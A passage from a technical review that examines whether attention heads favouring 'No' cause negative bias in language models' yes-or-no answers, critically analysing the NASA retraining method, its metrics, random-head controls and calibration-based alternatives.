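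The "I don't know" option mostly replaced answers that would otherwise have been "No". When Qwen lacked the knowledge, about 94% of its "No" answers changed to "Unanswerable", compared with 30% to 46% of its "Yes" answers. GPT-4o showed a smaller gap in the same direction. This supports the idea that many of the "No" answers were guesses.

The option also reduced the number of correct answers the models gave. On facts that it knew, Qwen lost 60% of its correct "No" answers but only 9% of its correct "Yes" answers, so its $\Delta$ in the yes or no format fell from 0.34 to −0.25. The negative value mostly reflects the many "No" questions that Qwen now declined to answer, although read literally it would mean a lean towards "Yes".

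Chain of thought raised the average bias score in every group. Song and colleagues describe this as an amplification of the bias, but not every model fits that description. In GPT-4o and Mistral, the lean towards "No" in the yes or no format increased, in Mistral from 0.06 to 0.33 where knowledge was absent. In Qwen, that lean fell slightly in all three groups, and the bias score rose only because the multiple-choice lean fell much more. In Llama, the bias score rose on known facts and fell in the other two groups.

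One of their examples suggests how reasoning can lead a model to a wrong rejection. GPT-4o correctly answered "Yes" when they asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it correctly named the author, Matt Cohen, but then wrote that no widely available information indicated that Cohen had studied there. This reasoning points towards rejection, so it can explain the final answer without any extra attention to the word "No" in the instruction.

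### Answering with a letter

In a third format, Song and colleagues kept the original question and listed "Yes" and "No" after it as options. For instance, a question about whether restaurants get the origin of meatballs wrong ended with "(A) Yes (B) No".

In most cases this reduced the lean towards "No" and improved the overall score for Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o, compared with the ordinary yes or no format. Mistral was the exception. Song and colleagues infer that having to produce the word "No" is one of the main causes of the bias.

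This result is consistent with an explanation based on attention, even though "No" is still in the prompt and heads can still attend to it. In the proposed mechanism, heads also have to copy the word to the output, and copying "No" does little to make the model choose "B". The bias should therefore shrink in this format if copying causes it. It should also shrink if the model tends to output "No" whatever the prompt contains, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

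The new format also puts the options after the question, so the causal mask no longer prevents the model's representations of "Yes" and "No" from using information about it. Heads could then attend to the word that the model has marked as correct, instead of favouring the same word every time. Song and colleagues give no NAS scores for this format, but measuring them would show whether the heads still favour "No". If they did, but the model no longer leaned towards answering "No", that would at least show that attention to the word isn't enough to produce the bias.

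### Does attention change when the behaviour does?

They did measure attention in the yes or no format, for the three open models. Because chain of thought and added texts make the sequence much longer, they divided the model NAS by the number of tokens before the answer, including any reasoning that the model had written:

$$\text{mNAS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{heads } h} \text{NAS}^{h}$$

Here $M$ is the total number of tokens. The table puts this per-token score beside the behaviour on facts that the models knew:

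| Model and prompt | Per-token NAS | Lean towards "No" | Negative bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 5.88 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Llama, "I don't know" option | 4.90 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama, relevant text | 1.56 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama, chain of thought | 4.65 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, plain | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, "I don't know" option | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Qwen, relevant text | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
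| Qwen, chain of thought | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Mistral, plain | 1.95 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" option | 2.19 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| Mistral, relevant text | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Mistral, chain of thought | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The per-token NAS and the bias score match best for the "I don't know" option, which lowered both in Llama and Qwen and raised both in Mistral. Song and colleagues take this as support for the attention explanation. In Mistral, however, the NAS agrees only with the bias score. Mistral's lean in the yes or no format, where they measured attention, moved further away from "No", and the bias score rose because its multiple-choice lean moved even further.

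The option also adds a third candidate to the instruction. If "Unanswerable" takes some of the attention that "Yes" and "No" received before, the combined weight on the two words falls and NAS shrinks, even if the ratio between them stays the same. A lower combined weight can't explain Qwen's change of sign, which requires attention to shift towards "Yes" in at least some heads.

Chain of thought is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Compared with the plain prompt, per-token NAS was lower in all three models, but the average bias score was higher. Song and colleagues instead compare chain of thought with the added text, and correctly point out that the condition with the higher NAS also has the higher bias. The mismatch is clearest in Mistral, where per-token NAS halved while the lean moved from −0.15 to zero on known facts and from 0.06 to 0.33 where knowledge was absent. In Qwen,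 by contrast, attention and the lean in the yes or no format both fell slightly.

In Llama, per-token NAS also stayed about the same whether the model had the relevant knowledge (5.88) or lacked it (5.71), although the lean towards "No" rose from 0.10 to 0.64. Something other than a change in this score must therefore explain why Llama answers "No" so much more often when it lacks the knowledge. The hypothesis could still be right, since a constant push towards "No" would also affect uncertain answers most. In Qwen, the score did rise when the knowledge was absent, from 0.69 to 0.98.

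The models' ranking by per-token NAS doesn't match their ranking by bias towards "No". Llama has by far the highest per-token NAS, followed by Mistral and then Qwen. But Qwen leans most strongly towards "No", and Mistral leans towards "Yes" on known facts.

### How extra tokens lower the average

Part of the mismatch under chain of thought may come from the averaging. In the example prompt, a head that gives "No" a weight of 0.30 and "Yes" 0.10 at all 16 counted positions has an NAS of 7.0, or 0.25 per token.

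If the model writes 200 more tokens of reasoning before it answers, the head mostly attends to the reasoning during those tokens, and its weights on the two words drop to 0.03 and 0.01. They return to 0.30 and 0.10 at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The total NAS rises to 16.2, but the average over what are now 228 tokens falls to 0.07.

The per-token score has fallen by more than 70%, although the head's attention when the model answers hasn't changed. If the head copies both words equally, its direct push towards "No" hasn't changed either. The undivided score more than doubled, which is misleading in the opposite direction. Neither score shows whether attention to "No" matters more or less after a chain of thought.

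Adding text to the prompt can have the same effect, because the heads attend to many tokens unrelated to the answer words. This may explain why per-token NAS fell by 73% in Llama and by 92% in Mistral when the prompt included the relevant facts, far more than the bias changed. The bias also fell in most cases, so the score moved in the right direction, but a longer prompt would probably have lowered the score even if the added text were irrelevant. A control with text of the same length but without the relevant facts would show how much of the drop is due to length. Reporting the weights at the final position would avoid the problem.

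### The same pattern with other answers

Researchers have also looked for this kind of link with answers other than "Yes" and "No". In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) took two-option questions and added a sentence in which the user says the answer is probably (B). On questions about whether a sentence about sports is plausible, the addition lowered accuracy from 75% to 61% for Mistral 7B and from 63% to 55% for Vicuna 7B, an older open model.

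For one example question, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to "A" and "B", averaged over the heads in the last layer:

| Model and prompt | Weight on "A" | Weight on "B" | "B" relative to "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, neutral | 0.0066 | 0.0112 | 1.71 |
| Vicuna, with suggestion | 0.0044 | 0.0202 | 4.63 |
| Mistral, neutral | 0.0016 | 0.0007 | 0.44 |
| Mistral, with suggestion | 0.0011 | 0.0231 | 20.30 |

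With the suggestion, the models switched from the right answer, A, to B, and their attention also shifted from "A" to "B". But Sun and Kok added up the weights on every "B" in the prompt, and the suggestion contains one, so some of the increase in attention to "B" would occur even if the heads treated each letter as before. The drop in attention to "A" is small in both models and could reflect competition from the additional tokens.

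With the neutral prompt, Vicuna gave "B" 1.71 times as much attention as "A" but still answered A. This is a counterexample to the general claim that the candidate with more attention appears in the response. But it covers only one prompt and one layer, and heads in earlier layers may have given "A" more attention.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct extension of NAS. It replaces "No" and "Yes" with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words and calls the result the stereotype attention score. The questions come from existing tests of gender bias, and each offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an answer saying that it can't be determined, which is always correct. The paper analyzes attention on one of these tests, StereoSet, in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ, a 32B model trained for reasoning.

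When a model chose the stereotypical answer, its heads attended more to the stereotypical words, and when it chose the opposite answer, they attended more to the anti-stereotypical ones. When it chose "unknown", they attended about equally to both. The largest changes were in a few clusters of heads, for instance in layers 14 to 17 of the 7B model.

The association is clear, but it fits better with heads that follow the answer than with heads that have a fixed preference, because the sign of the score in these clusters reversed when the answer did. Heads that follow the answer would produce a positive correlation in any model, biased or not, as in the error-free model at the start of this section. Pearman and colleagues suggest that the clusters play a decisive role in choosing the answer, but they didn't intervene on the clusters.

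Pearman and colleagues also found that chain of thought made attention more balanced overall but did not reliably reduce the bias. On StereoSet, the preference for stereotypical over anti-stereotypical answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.66 to 0.42 in the 7B model, stayed at 0.75 in the 32B model, and doubled from 0.35 to 0.70 in QwQ. A mismatch like the one in Song and colleagues' figures for Mistral therefore appears in other models and with other words. Pearman and colleagues also add up attention over all positions, so the length of the reasoning may again affect the score.

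Small classifiers trained on the internal states of four layers per model usually predicted well whether the model would answer "Yes" or "No", apart from some in the earliest layers. They did well both in layers with little biased attention and in layers with a lot of it. Information about the coming answer is evidently spread widely through the model, so a head that attends to the matching words may be responding to this information instead of creating it.

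A model's attention to a word isn't always related to whether it uses that word in its answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a particular word and measured its attention to that word in the instruction just before it answered. On prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, the average attention weight was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. This average covers all heads, so it could hide differences in a few of them. Model NAS adds up scores over all heads, so it can hide such differences too.

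### What these correlations support

An individual head's attention is some evidence of what the head does. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares where heads attend in text with repeated passages to how strongly they copy, as measured by intervening on them. The two are significantly correlated, but with a lot of scatter. Attention scores are therefore a reasonable way to choose heads for closer study. Yu and colleagues use NAS in this way to select heads to retrain.

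A model's attention to the answer words and its confidence in "No" also appear to be related across prompts, at least in the four models that Yu and colleagues tested. This relation doesn't show that the attention causes the confidence, because an early judgement that the proposal is false could also direct attention to "No".

The evidence that attention is related to the bias itself is weaker. If it were, the score should be higher where wrong "No" answers are more common. This holds for Qwen2.5 as questions go beyond what it knows, but hardly at all for Llama 3.1. Researchers could settle more of this with existing data, without any intervention. They could take only questions where "Yes" is right, measure attention at the final position with the answer words in both orders, and check whether it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones within a single test set.

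## What happens when the heads that favour "No" are retrained?

A correlation can't show whether attention shapes the answer or the other way round. Changing the attention heads and then measuring the answers is a better test. Yu and colleagues did this with a training method they call negative attention score alignment (NASA), which adjusts only a small number of heads that favour "No".

### How NASA works

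1. Yu and colleagues start from the HotpotQA prompts that they use to select negative heads. The model had answered each question correctly in its own words, and "Yes" is always the right response.
2. The model answers these prompts. Those that it wrongly answers with "No" become the training data, with some set aside for validation. Those that it answers with "Yes" serve as a reference for when to stop.
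3. Yu and colleagues pick the heads with consistently high NAS on all these prompts and rank them by score.
4. Starting from the top, they train one head at a time on the wrong "No" answers. They change only the weights that produce the head's queries and keys.

The training questions suit the purpose well because the model gave the right answer when asked openly but answered "No" when asked to confirm it. The error is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

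Training only on "Yes" could easily create the opposite bias, and changing one head can alter the scores of others. Three rules are meant to prevent this. They rely on NAS, measured on the validation questions after each pass through the training data:

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The head's NAS or the model NAS rises from one pass to the next, or the head's NAS falls below 0.5 | Training moves on to the next head |
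| Update cancellation | Either score is higher than before work on this head began | The head gets its old weights back |
| Early halting | Model NAS is below its lowest value on the prompts the model correctly answered with "Yes" | All training ends |

The last condition is loose, because it lets training continue well past the point where the wrongly rejected questions have the same average NAS as the correctly accepted ones.

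### The training target is the word "Yes"

The name suggests that NASA trains heads to divide their attention more evenly between "Yes" and "No". It doesn't. For each training question, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{prompt})$$

This formula does not include NAS. NAS determines which heads to train and when to stop, but within those limits, training can make any change to the queries and keys that makes "Yes" more probable.

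Such a change need not involve the two answer words, because a head's query and key weights affect its attention to every token. Take the toy head that gives "No" a weight of 0.30 and "Yes" 0.10, where each word pushes towards itself by 2 per unit of weight. Training could change it in several ways:

| Change | Weight on "No" | Weight on "Yes" | NAS at this position | Push towards "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
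| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| The two weights swap | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| Most of the weight moves to an attention sink | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A word in the question that favours "Yes" gains 0.20 from irrelevant tokens | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0 |

All three changes reduce the loss. The last one removes the push towards "No" without changing NAS, and the rules would allow it because they apply only when the score rises or is very low.

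The rules also make a fall in NAS weak evidence about the mechanism. Update cancellation discards every change that raises NAS on the validation questions, so a lower score there largely results from the procedure. Attention can also shift as a by-product of training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, fine-tuned a model on about 200 generic assistant examples. Some heads then attended more often to an answer letter the user had suggested, although no training example contained a suggestion.

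NASA leaves the value and output weights and all feed-forward blocks unchanged, so any effect on the answers must start with a change in where some heads attend. This is causal evidence that the attention patterns of a few heads can control how often a model answers "Yes", but it does not establish whether their attention to the word "No" causes the effect.

### More "Yes" answers in every test

Yu and colleagues applied NASA to the same four models and five test sets as before. Each cell gives the value before and after retraining:

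| Model and test set | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Model NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 0.795 / 0.875 | 0.919 / 0.864 | 0.871 / 0.877 | 161 / 55 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 0.772 / 0.861 | 0.882 / 0.802 | 0.842 / 0.830 | 114 / 34 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, StrategyQA | 0.676 / 0.690 | 0.923 / 0.907 | 0.778 / 0.771 | 108 / 72 |
| Qwen2 7B, StrategyQA | 0.694 / 0.742 | 0.921 / 0.907 | 0.829 / 0.844 | 210 / 107 |
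| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.336 / 0.838 | 0.587 / 0.531 | 0.537 / 0.545 | 218 / 75 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.163 / 0.782 | 0.518 / 0.509 | 0.501 / 0.512 | 116 / 77 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, GSM8K | 0.837 / 0.887 | 0.546 / 0.541 | 0.533 / 0.524 | 160 / 66 |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 0.534 / 0.738 | 0.640 / 0.614 | 0.538 / 0.576 | 211 / 83 |

Recall rose and model NAS fell in all 20 combinations of model and test set. Precision fell in 19. Accuracy rose in 14 and fell in 6. The average gain in accuracy was one percentage point, compared with 18 points for recall. The largest gain in accuracy was 5.8 points, for Mistral on MuSiQue.

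Yu and colleagues put more weight on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which rose in all 20 combinations. They take this as a sign of better reasoning. But F1 doesn't count correct "No" answers, so a model can raise its score by answering "Yes" more often. On a test set where half the right answers are "Yes", a model that answered "Yes" to everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Llama's F1 on GSM8K rose from 0.428 to 0.650, still slightly below 0.667. On the two mathematics sets, five of the eight F1 scores after retraining are below 0.667 and the other three are at most 0.01 above it.

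Retraining the heads barely changed the models' accuracy on questions that didn't ask them to confirm a proposed answer. Yu and colleagues tested the models on MuSiQue, GSM8K and AR-LSAT questions in their original form, and none of the 12 accuracies changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Calibration improved in Mistral, the only model whose calibration is compared before and after retraining. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell on all five sets, for instance from 0.278 to 0.212 on MuSiQue and from 0.301 to 0.269 on GSM8K. Mistral was still far too confident on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 51%.

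### Where the lean ends up

After retraining, Llama answered "Yes" to about 79% of the 2,000 GSM8K questions, including about 74% of those where "No" was right. These figures follow from its recall and precision. "Yes" was the right answer to 1,001 questions and "No" to 999. Llama's recall of 0.838 means that it correctly answered "Yes" to 839 questions. Its precision of 0.531 means that these were 53.1% of all its "Yes" answers, so it answered "Yes" about 1,580 times and was wrong in about 741 of them.

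The same calculation for StrategyQA, where "Yes" is right 47% of the time, gives a very different picture. All figures below except recall are calculated from the published ones:

| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA before | StrategyQA after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers when "Yes" is right (recall) | 80% | 88% | 34% | 84% |
| "Yes" answers when "No" is right | 6% | 12% | 24% | 74% |
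| "Yes" answers overall | 40% | 47% | 29% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Criterion | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.57 | −0.82 |

On StrategyQA, retraining removed Llama's lean towards "No", and the model answered "Yes" almost exactly as often as it should. On GSM8K, it replaced a lean towards "No" with a stronger lean towards "Yes". Llama accepted most solutions whether they were right or wrong, and was no better at telling them apart than before.

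The other three sets show the same pattern. Llama's share of "Yes" answers rose from 32% to 42% on MuSiQue, from 28% to 42% on AR-LSAT and from 45% to 82% on MATH. Its sensitivity stayed at about 1.5, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. The MATH result is the worst, because Llama was close to balanced before retraining and strongly biased towards "Yes" afterwards.

So NASA changed Llama's criterion but not its sensitivity. One would expect a more neutral criterion to produce the small gains in accuracy on StrategyQA and MuSiQue. Adding a fixed amount to the logit of "Yes" would have much the same effect and also explain why the shift was largest in mathematics, where Llama was mostly guessing.

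Mistral's share of "Yes" answers also rose, from 16% to 77% on GSM8K and from 13% to 66% on MATH. Gemma already leaned towards "Yes" on both sets, and retraining made it lean further. Nothing in the procedure would have prevented this, because "No" is never the right answer in the training or validation questions, and the stopping rules track attention on HotpotQA, not the balance of answers.

### Were the new false positives only guesses before?

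Yu and colleagues note the large increase in "Yes" answers on the mathematics sets and suggest that further research could add constraints to the training. But they don't consider the loss of correct "No" answers a deterioration. In their view, a biased model rejects some wrong answers only because it rejects nearly everything, so when one of these "No" answers becomes a "Yes", the model's answers match its actual knowledge better.

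They test this by grouping questions according to whether the original model answered them correctly in open form and how confident it was in that answer. If it gave the right answer itself, it had the information needed to reject a wrong one. If retraining mostly changed lucky guesses, correct rejections should remain more often where the model confidently gave the right answer than where it confidently gave a wrong one.

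The table shows the share of correct "No" answers that retraining turned into a wrong "Yes", for questions with a confident open answer:

| Model | MuSiQue, open answer right / wrong | GSM8K, open answer right / wrong | AR-LSAT, open answer right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6% / 14% | 59% / 52% | 23% / 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% / 10% | 78% / 74% | 21% / 25% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% / 1% | 27% / 19% | 13% / 15% |
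| Qwen2 7B | 1% / 2% | 21% / 23% | 11% / 13% |

The prediction holds for all four models on MuSiQue and AR-LSAT, although the differences on AR-LSAT are small. It fails for three of the four on GSM8K. When Llama could confidently solve a GSM8K problem and had correctly rejected a wrong solution to it, it accepted that solution after retraining in 59% of cases. It is hard to justify calling those rejections lucky guesses, unless being able to solve a problem is weak evidence of being able to check a proposed solution.

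Yu and colleagues also point out that wrong "No" answers changed to "Yes" most often where the model knew the answer. In Llama on MuSiQue, 36% of the confident wrong "No" answers changed, compared with 6% of the correct rejections in the table. Improved judgement would produce this pattern, but so would a shift in the criterion. When a model can distinguish right from wrong answers fairly well, "Yes" is correct for most of the questions where it only narrowly answers "No", and these change first. In GSM8K, where sensitivity is near zero, the two rates were 66% and 59%.

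### Other answer words and other instructions

NASA trains on one instruction and one pair of answer words. To see whether the effect depends on these, Yu and colleagues tested Llama with "True" and "False", with "Correct" and "Wrong", and with two paraphrases of the instruction. Retraining raised F1 in all 12 tests. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points with the new words and by up to 2.8 with the new instructions. The researchers conclude that the effect generalises beyond particular words to the meaning of the answers.

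Since F1 favours "Yes", the share of positive answers is more informative. It can be estimated from accuracy and F1, to within a few percentage points if the model nearly always gives one of the two permitted answers. For the four-example prompt it follows from precision and recall:

| Llama 3 8B, test set and prompt | Positive answers before | Positive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original instruction | 29% | 79% |
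| GSM8K, "demands a clear Yes or No answer" | 38% | 57% |
| GSM8K, "obligated to answer either Yes or No" | 69% | 90% |
| GSM8K, with four worked examples | 66% | 82% |
| MATH, "True" or "False" | 30% | 52% |
| MATH, "Correct" or "Wrong" | 84% | 90% |

The correct share is 50% in every row. Retraining always pushed the model towards the positive answer, whichever way it leaned at the start. With "True" and "False", this nearly removed the bias. In the three rows where Llama already answered "Yes" or "Correct" too often, it increased the bias, although F1 improved there too. Yu and colleagues describe NASA as still effective against negative bias when the prompt includes worked examples, but on GSM8K Llama had no negative bias left in that setting.

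The middle rows also show how much the lean depends on details other than the answer words. All three instructions offer "Yes" and "No" in that order, yet the share of "Yes" answers before retraining ranged from 29% to 69%. For attention to the two words to explain this range, it would have to change considerably with the phrasing around them. Yu and colleagues report no NAS for the paraphrases.

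The transfer to "True" and "Correct" makes it unlikely that retraining merely taught the heads to attend to the token "Yes". The heads may respond to something the positive words have in common, or they may equally respond to position. The positive word comes first in the instructions that Yu and colleagues print, so retraining could have shifted attention from the second option to the first. A test with "No or Yes" would distinguish these explanations, but they don't report one.

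### Retraining random heads

For comparison, Yu and colleagues also retrained randomly chosen heads. In another variant they kept the selected heads but updated only the query weights. The results for Llama and Mistral separate model NAS from behaviour more clearly than any of the correlations:

| Model and version | StrategyQA: model NAS | StrategyQA: recall | GSM8K: model NAS | GSM8K: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
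| Llama, original | 161 | 0.795 | 218 | 0.336 |
| Llama, NASA | 55 | 0.875 | 75 | 0.838 |
| Llama, queries only | 96 | 0.836 | 124 | 0.688 |
| Llama, random heads | −508 | 0.789 | −434 | 0.482 |
| Mistral, original | 114 | 0.772 | 116 | 0.163 |
| Mistral, NASA | 34 | 0.861 | 77 | 0.782 |
| Mistral, queries only | 72 | 0.837 | 127 | 0.463 |
| Mistral, random heads | 751 | 0.784 | 1,055 | 0.287 |

With retrained random heads, Llama and Mistral answered "Yes" on StrategyQA about as often as the original models, which did so 40% and 41% of the time respectively. If model NAS approximated the lean of the whole model, Llama should have strongly favoured "Yes" and Mistral should have answered "No" far more than before. On AR-LSAT, Llama's score fell from 178 to −818, which should have meant higher recall, but recall fell from 0.297 to 0.249.

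Mistral shows the reverse mismatch. On every test set, retraining random heads multiplied its model NAS by at least six, yet also raised its recall slightly or moderately. Recall probably rose because the training target was "Yes".

The dissociation is evidence against model NAS as a measure of the bias, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. Model NAS is a sum over all heads, so retraining could change it by hundreds through heads that have no effect on the answer. A smaller set of heads that do copy "No" could still cause the bias, but their contribution would be hard to see in the total.

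Updating only the queries gave a less dramatic but more informative result, because it involved the selected heads and the same stopping rules. In Mistral, model NAS, which is supposed to measure the bias towards "No", ended above its original value on four of the five test sets, yet the bias shrank and recall rose on all five. On MATH, for example, NAS rose from 118 to 153 while recall rose from 0.136 to 0.384.

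Training only the queries gave a higher F1 than full NASA in 5 of the 20 combinations, and in 4 of those the model NAS was also higher. Yu and colleagues infer that F1 and NAS stop moving in opposite directions during one phase of training, and they say their stopping rules are meant to limit the damage. This inference describes the mismatch but doesn't explain it. Mistral's scores also come from the end of a training run that used those rules.

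### Does it matter which heads are retrained?

In response to the random-head results, Yu and colleagues say that identifying the right heads is crucial and that NAS helps to do so. They see the erratic changes in model NAS as a result of altering unrelated heads. NASA had a higher F1 than random retraining in 19 of 20 combinations and higher recall in all 20. Heads with a high NAS are evidently better targets for retraining than random ones if the aim is more "Yes" answers.

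This comparison answers the objection that NAS is useless for choosing heads. It does not show that the chosen heads cause the bias, or that the retraining works because their NAS falls. The comparison also looks weaker on accuracy, where retraining random heads did better in 10 combinations and NASA in 9, with one tie.

NAS selects heads that both prefer "No" and give the answer words a substantial share of their attention. Retraining heads with the second property might change the answer effectively whichever word they prefer. A fairer control would use heads that attend just as much to the two words but divide their attention evenly or favour "Yes". If training those heads to produce "Yes" worked equally well, the preference for "No" would be irrelevant.

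It is also unclear whether the random heads received comparable training. Early stopping applies once a head's score is below 0.5, and the average Llama head scored only 0.16 on StrategyQA. Under the same rules, most random heads would have stopped after a single pass, while the selected heads could continue for up to 30. But those rules should also have cancelled any update that raised the model NAS, and Mistral's rose by 600 to 1,300 on the test sets. This suggests that the rules were switched off for the random heads, although Yu and colleagues don't say. Either way, the two groups differed in their training as well as in how they were chosen.

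They also report only one result per model for random heads, which may not be representative. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, compared removing heads thought to carry social bias with removing each of ten random sets of heads per model, matched by layer. The share of biased answers after random removals had a null band from 0.641 to 1.000, so comparison with a single random set could have made almost any result look good or bad.

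A more basic problem is that a successful change at some location is poor evidence that the behaviour originates there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that such a success doesn't show that the component is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to change it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example using 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. A simple intervention on these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads often had no noticeable effect.

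When training was used to find the best possible change for each set of heads, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the output weights of every attention layer. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the full fine-tuning even when trained alone. The selected heads had seemed important because the earlier intervention was weak.

NASA can only redirect a head's attention, whereas Wang and Veitch could add a new vector to the head's output. This restriction may make random heads worse for NASA. But NASA's learning rate was low, and its strict stopping rules may have ended the training of random heads early, so random heads could also have done worse because they were trained too little. A more informative test would train selected and random heads until both groups produce the same share of "Yes" answers, then compare how large a change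 each group required.

### Heads that share keys

"One head at a time" is also not quite accurate for most of these models, because they use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values. Changing the key weights for one head therefore changes the attention of every head in its group. *GQA* (2023) introduced this design to save memory.

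Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads in each layer, so four query heads share each key head, according to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025). *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) also describe models whose query heads share key heads. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives groups of four for an earlier version of Mistral 7B and groups of seven for Qwen2.5 7B, the successor of the Qwen model that Yu and colleagues used. Gemma 7B is the exception, with 16 query heads and 16 key heads per layer, according to the table in *Gemma* (2024).

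Yu and colleagues don't mention shared keys. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) handles them explicitly by identifying which key and value heads belong to the selected query heads. Without such a step, retraining one negative head in Llama also changes three unselected heads, and early stopping checks only the selected head's score and the total.

The queries-only variant avoids this problem, because each head has its own query weights. The last column shows how much of NASA's gain in recall remained when the keys stayed fixed. It is calculated over four test sets, leaving out AR-LSAT, where Qwen's result with queries alone was an extreme outlier (a recall of 0.574, compared with 0.182 for NASA):

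| Model | Heads per key | Gain in recall with queries only, relative to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 1 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 53% |
| Qwen2 7B | 7 | 37% |

In models where more heads share a key, more of the effect depended on changing the keys. Part of NASA's effect may therefore have come through heads outside the selected set. This is tentative, because there were only four models, they also differ in other ways, and Gemma's gains were small. Researchers could check it by measuring how the attention of the unselected heads in each group changed, or by giving every retrained head its own copy of the key weights.

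## What else could produce the same bias?

Retraining a few attention heads made models answer "Yes" more often, but adding a fixed amount to the logit of "Yes" would have had much the same effect. Several other mechanisms could produce too many "No" answers even if no head attended more to "No" than to "Yes" in the instruction. These mechanisms could occur together, and some could combine with attention to the answer words.

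### A standing preference for the output word

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model favors the word "No" whatever the prompt contains. If the later layers add something in the direction of the stored vector for "No" on every prompt, or if that vector is unusually long, "No" has an advantage. Training could easily create such preferences, because it rewards a model for giving common words a high probability.

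Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found a preference of this kind in GPT-3. When the model sorted texts into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to favor categories whose names were more frequent on the web (correlation 0.67).

They proposed measuring such preferences with an input that has no content. In one test, the prompt gave two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", followed by "N/A" where the next review should have been. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided the probability of each label by its probability on the empty input. Applied to yes or no questions, the corrected model answers "No" only if

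$$\log\frac{P(\text{No})}{P(\text{Yes})} > \log\frac{P_{\text{N/A}}(\text{No})}{P_{\text{N/A}}(\text{Yes})}$$

The right side is the same for every question with that prompt, so the method subtracts a constant from the gap between the two logits. It raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

A newer method, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), estimates the constant from real questions. It averages the log probability of each answer word over 100 questions, with equal numbers of each right answer, then subtracts that average from the word's log probability on all other questions. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, half base and half instruction-tuned. The yes or no part of the test had about 6,600 questions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, properties of objects and everyday situations. With two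 worked examples in the prompt, the models leaned moderately towards "No".

The table shows the results for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Bias here is how far the share of "Yes" answers is from 50%, so a bias of 0.410 means the model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. The corrected values follow from the published changes.

| Test set | Accuracy before / after RBCorr | Bias before | Bias after content-free calibration | Bias after RBCorr |
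|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74% / 87% | 0.203 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 59% / 88% | 0.410 | 0.287 | 0.009 |
| Properties of objects (COMPS) | 79% / 87% | 0.185 | 0.087 | 0.011 |
| Everyday situations (EWoK) | 66% / 73% | 0.305 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

On bAbI, Llama could evidently tell most right answers from wrong ones but set the threshold between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. Subtracting one number for each answer word nearly removed the bias in all four sets, without changing any attention head. A standing preference for one answer word would produce this result.

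But attention to the answer words could produce the same result. Suppose the toy copying head from earlier pushes the logit gap by 0.4 towards "No" on every question. The average gap over a balanced set of questions includes this 0.4, so subtracting the average removes it. An empty input like "N/A" doesn't separate the two causes either, because the instruction and its answer words are still in the prompt. Calibration can therefore show that a constant push exists, but not which part of the model causes it.

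How well a correction transfers is more informative. A preference built into the output weights should remain when the prompt or the questions change. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this by using a correction from one setting in another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy:

| What changed | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
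| Test set | 200 of 912 (21.9%) |
| Model, within one family | 105 of 1,008 (10.4%) |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10.4%) |

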